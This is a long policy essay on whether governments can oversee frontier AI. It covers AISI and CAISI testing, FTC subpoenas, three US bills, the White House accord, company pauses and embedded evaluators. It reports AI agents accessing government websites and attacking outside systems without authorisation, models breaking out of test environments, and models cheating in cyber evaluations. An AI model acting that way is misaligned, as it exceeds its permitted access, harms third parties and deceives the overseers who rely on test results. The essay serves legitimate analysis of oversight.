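Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the industry they are meant to control. It can produce weak rules, or strict ones that shut out competitors. Neither lobbying alone nor a rule that a company likes proves capture, because companies and the public sometimes want the same thing. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a critic alleging capture must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought and plausibly caused the change.

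Independent audits are a good test of the claim that regulation is outdated. In June 2025, an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned recommended outside evaluations of frontier models. Legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to California's SB 53 in July, then removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also began with such a requirement, which was removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry lobbied before California's law was weakened.

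This meets most of Carpenter's standard, but the cause remains uncertain. Legislators may have feared a second veto or doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators. Anthropic, which favours outside evaluation, concedes that a mature group of evaluators doesn't yet exist. Drafts and meeting records could help settle the question. In the dispute over data centres, Nemitz notes, journalists found that the final EU text differed by only a couple of words from what industry had requested. Similar evidence about the audit clauses would strongly suggest industry influence.

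Some evidence, however, suggests that Anthropic is not only trying to avoid scrutiny. It supported an Illinois law that kept mandatory audits, and its proposed 10^25 threshold would probably cover many of its own models that California's law misses.

The details of enforcement may matter more than the threshold. One option in Anthropic's framework would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's danger, so it would have to rely on what developers and outside evaluators reported. Anthropic warns that companies might seek out lenient evaluators and suggests that the government could assign evaluators at random. If Congress adopted the rest of the plan but dropped random assignment at the companies' request, critics would have good evidence of regulatory capture.

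## Whether governments can oversee frontier AI

A law that makes companies test their models achieves little if no official can judge the results. Sceptics of regulation often make this point, and it applies to any plan to move decisions from companies to the state. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, has five components for frontier AI: information about models and accidents, the expertise to interpret it, legal power, money, and speed.

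One component of oversight can rarely replace another. An untrained health inspector could miss spoiled meat even with the right to enter any kitchen, and a trained one who can't close the restaurant can only advise the owner to throw the meat away. Britain has built up expertise and money but has no legal power over the companies, whereas the European Union started with legal power. The United States, where the leading companies are based, has given its civilian testing body rather little money, expertise or legal power.

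### What governments can see

To oversee a frontier AI company, officials need to see its models before release, preferably while the company is still using them internally. They also need to hear quickly when something goes wrong.

Before releasing a model, companies often show it to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But AISI can't compel any company to cooperate. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before AISI regained access.

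Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, and that OpenAI launched the model about a week later. A similar seventeen-day interruption then would have lasted longer than the whole period AISI had to find a problem before the public release.

AISI needs companies' permission to test their models, which also gives it a reason not to offend them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. There is little sign so far that AISI has become more lenient. In late September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, and OpenAI still let AISI test the next version in November.

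The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration has since renamed it to match the administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's testing of American models as based on "voluntary agreements" with developers. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it has a legal right to inspect.

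Such a right helps only if officials know there is something to ask about. In late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached US government websites. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tried to hack the Education Department's website. *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about these incidents as they happened. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's disclosures had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

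The damage may have been small, since the Census Bureau and the SEC make much of their data public. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) describes the models more mildly as having interacted with the sites "in unexpected ways". Still, former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems, and the public then learned of the incident from the company responsible. Sceptics can fairly ask how officials would monitor what happens inside OpenAI if they need the company to tell them what its agents did on official websites.

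But OpenAI didn't notice either, so the incident gives little reason to leave monitoring to the company. A deadline for reporting incidents, such as California's 15 days, doesn't help when nobody has spotted the incident. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Identifying them looks harder than reporting them.

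### Experts and their pay

AISI is the best evidence that a government can understand frontier AI. It started in November 2023 and, by its own count, had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several use AISI's free testing software.

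In December AISI published the results of its hardest test of hacking ability, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model never broke in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

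The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version. It did give the government an independent check on OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI had rated both models as reaching its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating.

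The next model will be harder to judge. If every strong model passes a test, the test can't show whether a new one is slightly or vastly more capable, so AISI has to build another, and the last one took five months to build. In July AISI also reported that models cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. During one routine evaluation, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, so examiners now also have to prevent such accidents during their own tests.

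Hiring more staff also would not give governments reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful AI systems, because the companies don't have that proof either. AISI says that no such proof exists and that the methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Governments find it hard to hire AI researchers because companies pay more. AISI's job advertisements have offered researchers up to about £145,000, and the ordinary US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, about half the entry-level pay that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise. Some people accept less because a government job lets them examine several companies' models, or because they would rather not work for the companies. AISI has found about a hundred such people, but it is less certain that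 governments could find several times as many and keep them for a decade.

The pay gap might affect officials' judgement as well as their number. An examiner who hopes to double their salary at OpenAI next year may hesitate before writing a damning report about the company. People also move from AI companies into government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and experience like that is hard to get anywhere else. Making officials wait two years before joining a company they had examined would protect their independence but make the jobs harder to fill.

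The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and it has many duties besides testing frontier models. It can call on a panel of up to 60 independent scientists, who can alert it to a dangerous model. In 2025 it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with safety evaluations. Hiring outsiders is a sensible way to start, but an agency that relies on them for long may struggle to tell when they are wrong.

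### Legal power and who controls it

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. For now this is only a request, because AISI cannot block a release.

CAISI can't block one either, and its duties conflict. It tests American models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but NIST also has it guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because few people still trusted it to do both.

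The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has much stronger powers of inspection. It can compel documents and testimony when it suspects a business of deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

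The FTC needed no new law to do this, which suggests the American government isn't helpless. But the FTC's power here is over consumer protection. It can act if a company promises customers that it tests every model thoroughly and doesn't, but if the company uses a dangerous model only internally, there are no customers of that model to mislead. The FTC also usually can't fine a business for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the business later breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it. Enforcement that slow would be of little use against a model replaced every few months.

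Presidents can also use these agencies for their own purposes. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the commission is now investigating Anthropic, which he has publicly attacked. The subpoena to OpenAI makes a vendetta against Anthropic less likely. Even so, a company being investigated by an agency the president controls might reasonably wonder whether better safeguards or better relations with the White House would end the investigation sooner.

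CAISI has been easier to restrain. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the administration to let it continue (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The executive order Trump had signed earlier that month gave the classified testing of models' cyber capability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

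The NSA probably knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency, so the government may have gained expertise from the change, but the public lost access to the results. CAISI has still published some work since the order, including assessments of at least two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with Britain's AISI, Kimi K3. However, the public results on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability came from AISI.

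### Money and speed

Running the models is one of the cheaper parts of testing them. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost very roughly $2,000, at a median of $168 each, while five months of skilled work on the network cost far more. AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

CAISI has much less, though the figures depend on what people count. House members (2026), in a letter asking for more money, put Congress's allocation for CAISI at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small for CAISI's tasks. If CAISI spent the whole $10 million on salaries of $200,000, it could employ 50 people but would have no money left for computers.

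NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, while the budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told him at a January hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

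Anthropic's election donation in February was twice Congress's allocation to CAISI, and the rival committee Leading the Future launched with about as much money as Obernolte thinks CAISI needs in a year. The American government can clearly afford these sums. Congress could fix CAISI's budget shortfall in one year, but closing the pay gap would also require changes to federal employment rules.

A regulator's speed depends mostly on whether it has staff and tests ready when a new model arrives. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. When AISI finds that a closed model is dangerous, the government may therefore have only about half a year to prepare for a similar open model that no company can withdraw.

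Officials can use AI to work faster. The Cabinet Office describes two pilots in which frontier models helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in British government systems. This helps a small staff do more, but it also makes the government a customer of the companies it may need to restrain. That relationship can become awkward, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows.

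### A circular argument

Opponents of regulation can argue that CAISI is poorly equipped to decide which models Americans may use. It has little money, it cannot match AI companies' salaries, and it sees their unreleased models only with their permission. The opponents conclude that the companies should keep making these decisions.

CAISI is weak partly because Congress has required so little of it. An agency whose work is optional struggles to justify a bigger budget. Examiners who can't require access to models get less practice, and ambitious researchers have less reason to join them. The agency therefore stays weak, and its weakness continues to seem like a good reason not to give it serious responsibilities.

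Passing a law does not by itself give a government the capacity to oversee frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, a requirement to test models before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Sceptics can argue that a weak agency with the power to approve models would be worse than none. It might delay a useful model for months because its staff could not tell whether the model was safe. It might also approve whatever companies submitted, and customers and courts would then trust those models too much.

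Britain and the EU have both started to oversee frontier AI, but in opposite orders. Britain hired experts first and gained access partly because companies found them useful. This produced good tests quickly, but a single request from the White House interrupted them. The EU passed a law first and then had to find people to enforce it. The EU's knowledge may lag for some years, but a company cannot stop cooperating without risking a fine.

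Some powers also take far less expertise to use than others. An official doesn't have to understand how a model works to fine a company that misses a deadline or refuses to hand over a document. Making developers liable for harm puts most of the burden on courts, which can hear experts from both sides. Judging whether an unreleased model is safe enough to approve is much harder. A government short of experts could start with reporting duties and liability, and take on approvals once its staff have examined a few dozen models.

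The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. A body the size of AISI could assign about 20 technical staff to each developer.

### How the United States learned to regulate aircraft

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903. For more than 20 years, an American could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. But Congress set up a research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, in 1915, with $5,000 for its first year. The committee opened a laboratory in 1920 and published wind-tunnel results that manufacturers used in their designs.

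The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Many people in the industry had asked for federal rules because the public was afraid to fly. The department had no corps of experienced inspectors and had to build one while regulating. In 1931 a wooden-winged Fokker airliner broke up over Kansas, killing all eight people on board, including the football coach Knute Rockne. The department grounded the type until operators had inspected the wings, and airlines soon turned to metal aircraft. Later crashes exposed a conflict of interest, since the department both ran the airways and investigated accidents on them. In 1938 Congress created a new aviation authority with a separate board to investigate accidents.

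So a government with few experts took charge of a new, highly technical industry, and its staff learned much of what they knew by regulating it. Like Britain with AISI, it also paid for its own research, and it did so for more than a decade before it issued a licence.

An agency that has built up expertise can lose it if the industry does most of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress created in 1958, came to rely on manufacturers' employees to check much of their work on its behalf. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX although its staff did not fully understand a new piece of flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

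Aircraft were also easier to regulate than frontier AI is. A plane crash is obvious, but OpenAI's agents could reach government websites without OpenAI noticing. Airliners keep much the same design for years after certification, while frontier firms often replace a model within months. Early regulators could accept learning from accidents because an airliner in 1931 carried about a dozen passengers, but it would be unacceptable to learn that way from an AI system that helps someone start a pandemic. The first federal aviation law came 23 years after the first flight, far longer than governments would have if transformative AI is only a year or two away.

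### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. All three would therefore give the government more legal power and at least some added expertise. They differ mainly in how the regulator would get information and when it could act.

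The FRONTIER Act would mainly improve the information that comes from the companies and their auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. They had published a longer draft seven weeks earlier, and the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The July version would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

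The longer draft would also have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An administration can currently rename CAISI or change its duties without asking Congress. A statute would make that harder, but a director appointed by a cabinet member would still feel political pressure.

The July version of the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone but still sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model it considered dangerous, but without such standards a company would have little way of knowing beforehand what counted as dangerous, and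 a court would have few criteria for reviewing the decision.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a power that the EU and the states lack. AISI now has a few days to find problems before the company's chosen launch date. Under the Act, the regulator would have more time because the launch would wait for its approval. But the Act would require more expertise than either of the other bills, and an understaffed office could easily cause the delays that sceptics predict. Approval at release would also come late for a model that a company had already used internally for months.

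The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach models earlier by placing government evaluators inside the companies. They would have ongoing, employee-like access to systems and staff, so they could watch models during internal use and learn how frontier developers work. The danger is that evaluators start to think like the people they work with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its on-site inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. AI companies change so fast that evaluators there might have to move much sooner.

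The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If OpenAI had to pay the people its agents attacked, it would have a financial reason to find out what the agents were doing, and victims could sue without waiting for a regulator to hire enough staff. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. At the pace AISI measured, models as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could by then have been available for anyone to download for about a year.

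Funding might remain a problem under all three, because Congress usually creates agencies in one law and funds them through separate yearly laws. New York avoids this by making large developers share the cost of administering its law. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and those fees now cover nearly half its budget. Reviews became faster, but critics complain that the agency has grown too attentive to the companies that pay for it.

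## Oversight that companies accept voluntarily

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The companies have accepted some checks that no law requires. The best known is a short agreement with the White House. Company leaders have also proposed slowing AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI have briefly held back some of their work.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord says companies should set up:

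1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
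4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The part about hacking follows a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had employees who saw the danger, and executives might have ignored a second internal team too.

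The board committee could help with oversight because auditors would report to it directly. But its independence depends on who can replace its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so directors who displease him may soon lose their seats.

All four layers report to the company itself. The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping a self-regulatory framework. The vice president said at the signing that the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

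Other laws give the accord slightly more force than its text suggests. The FTC could treat a false claim to follow the accord as deceptive. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it misled them about its safety controls. The administration can also pressure companies. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei during the Pentagon dispute, is a vice chair of the task force that deals with the signatories. A company might well keep its promises for fear of a similar dispute, but the public could not know what officials had demanded in private.

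The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies and the White House announced some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same date.

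Companies could hire auditors without completing an audit, because, as Stan points out, nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore comply with a thorough examination and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped to design the controls. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.

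The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, could fill that gap. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the report around the end of January. But Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that strict rules are not the aim.

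Citizens can read the accord because Trump posted it online, but they still can't read the framework for testing models. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked him on 9 September to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Proposals to slow down

Amodei told reporters at the signing that the accord was only "a start". He had published a more ambitious plan two weeks earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing, Amodei means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

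1. Each frontier firm gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

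Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The second step depends on the cooperation of other companies and the third on that of other countries. There has been a little progress on the third. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which followed on 30 November, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, so he is asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States limits China's access to chips.

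In the November essay, Amodei turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow, and would control the pace of progress across the frontier. A company could pass every safety test on its current model and still break the speed limit by letting that model improve the next one without enough human supervision.

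On the same day, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and move that limit as their safeguards improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

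OpenAI suggests perplexity as the scale for a limit like this. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5. A cap on perplexity therefore also caps pretraining loss, and it has the same reinforcement-learning loophole.

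Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020. By this measure, AI overtook people years before it could do most office jobs. Companies could still use perplexity to compare one model with the next, but it doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability at persuasion, hacking or science.

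Both plans leave it to companies and governments to decide how fast to go. Landemore and Tang want the public to decide that instead.

### What the first delays achieved

Anthropic announced several steps of its own in November. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This looks like a small first version of the speed limit that Amodei wants in law.

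The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If the effects simply added up, Anthropic would have to repeat the delay between 120 and 180 times to gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

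The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence. But its small size is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' training both continue. The six weeks may still be useful if Anthropic uses them to fix a weakness in its security, because the next model will then be safer even if it arrives at nearly the same time.

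OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model later gained limited internet access, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

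The company also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review applies to internal use, which laws tied to a product launch do not cover.

OpenAI's pause was more convincing than a promise because leaving a training cluster idle costs a lot of money. The pause affected sales much less than training. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched a range of more autonomous products. OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what counted as a solution and when to start again. According to Basu, Altman did say on the day of the conference that the company would delay going public until it could "make confident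 safety decisions", whereas Anthropic listed its shares in November.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

One company's delay achieves little because the others keep going. If all the companies agreed to delay, they would gain more time but might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks rather like a cartel's agreement to limit output. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

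A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a private group could not justify restraining it by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A court might be more lenient towards a pause in AI training than a ban on price competition, but company lawyers would be reckless to count on that.

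Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, perhaps on condition that officials attend the meetings and publish the terms. Or a regulator could set the pace of development, so that companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with one another. Either approach might make a slowdown work, but it would no longer be purely voluntary.

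Antitrust limits on coordination between AI companies also give the public some protection. If five companies could lawfully agree on how fast to develop AI, they could also agree to keep a useful but unprofitable model off the market and justify this as a safety measure.

### Examiners inside the company

Any agreement to slow down depends on whether companies believe one another. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same. Suppose it is 60% sure at first. An evaluator working inside the rival, who would catch and report cheating half of the time, then reports none. The chance that the rival is honest rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is exactly 75%. If the evaluator would catch cheating 80% of the time, the chance rises to 88%. If the evaluator would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance rises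 only to 68%, and the company should keep racing.

The quality and independence of the evaluators matter a great deal. Amodei gives as an example METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks embedded evaluators won't work without the state. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, under threat of severe fines. He argues that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and the same data as its staff, but a fifth of their pay, "will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic". If evaluators earned as much as the staff, Karpf suspects the money would come from people with a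 stake in the company. He finds the plan closer to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it audited.

Enron was an American energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved its accounts. Andersen staff worked permanently in Enron's Houston headquarters, and in 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both fees if its auditors objected too strongly.

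The comparison is a good warning about financial conflicts of interest, but it does not quite support Karpf's point about the state. Federal securities law required Enron to have an independent audit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could punish auditors who misled investors. Andersen still failed, because Enron chose and paid it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect audit firms and banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

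An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence matters. Polluting factories there each had to choose and pay an outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. Under the old rules, auditors reported many factories as just inside the legal limit when they were above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

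Government oversight also fails when officials don't use their power to punish. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve examiners, who had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

METR has less of a conflict of interest over payment than Andersen had. It says it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has also published unwelcome findings, including an August investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei relies on that investigation when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective".

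METR's lack of power is harder to defend. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR "is not meaningfully independent, is not sufficiently staffed" and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges adds that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which goes too far, since Amodei asks governments to make the same access compulsory for everybody. But Gyges is right about revocation. METR can inspect only what Anthropic lets it see, for as long as Anthropic allows, and it can't order a correction or stop a training run.

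Personal ties are a subtler problem. The people who work on AI safety form a small community, as Karpf notes, and many have worked together. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. An evaluator may hesitate to accuse a friend of concealing something, although former colleagues can also be harsh critics. Outsiders would take years to learn the work, but companies could reduce the risk by mixing AI specialists with people who have audited banks or investigated air crashes.

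Amodei writes that the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but this somewhat overstates the accord. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but not for ongoing access, so a firm that visits once a year and reads the documents it receives would meet its terms.

### From promises to law

The companies' best reply to Karpf is that voluntary steps give legislators something to copy. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when nobody required one. Other companies followed, and two years later SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory in California. In its summary of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what state law already requires, and Amodei has since supported the same requirements in his own essays.

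Embedded evaluators may also be moving from voluntary practice to legal requirement, and faster. The draft SAFE AI Act included them less than three months after Amodei's September essay, with the important change that they would work for the government. The accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) goes further than the accord does, arguing that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory".

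Voluntary promises can also delay a law, because legislators who believe companies are already taking responsibility for safety have less reason to vote for a regulator. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden administration that independent experts would help test their models before release. More than three years later the accord again calls for companies to hire outsiders, and Congress still hasn't required them to. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

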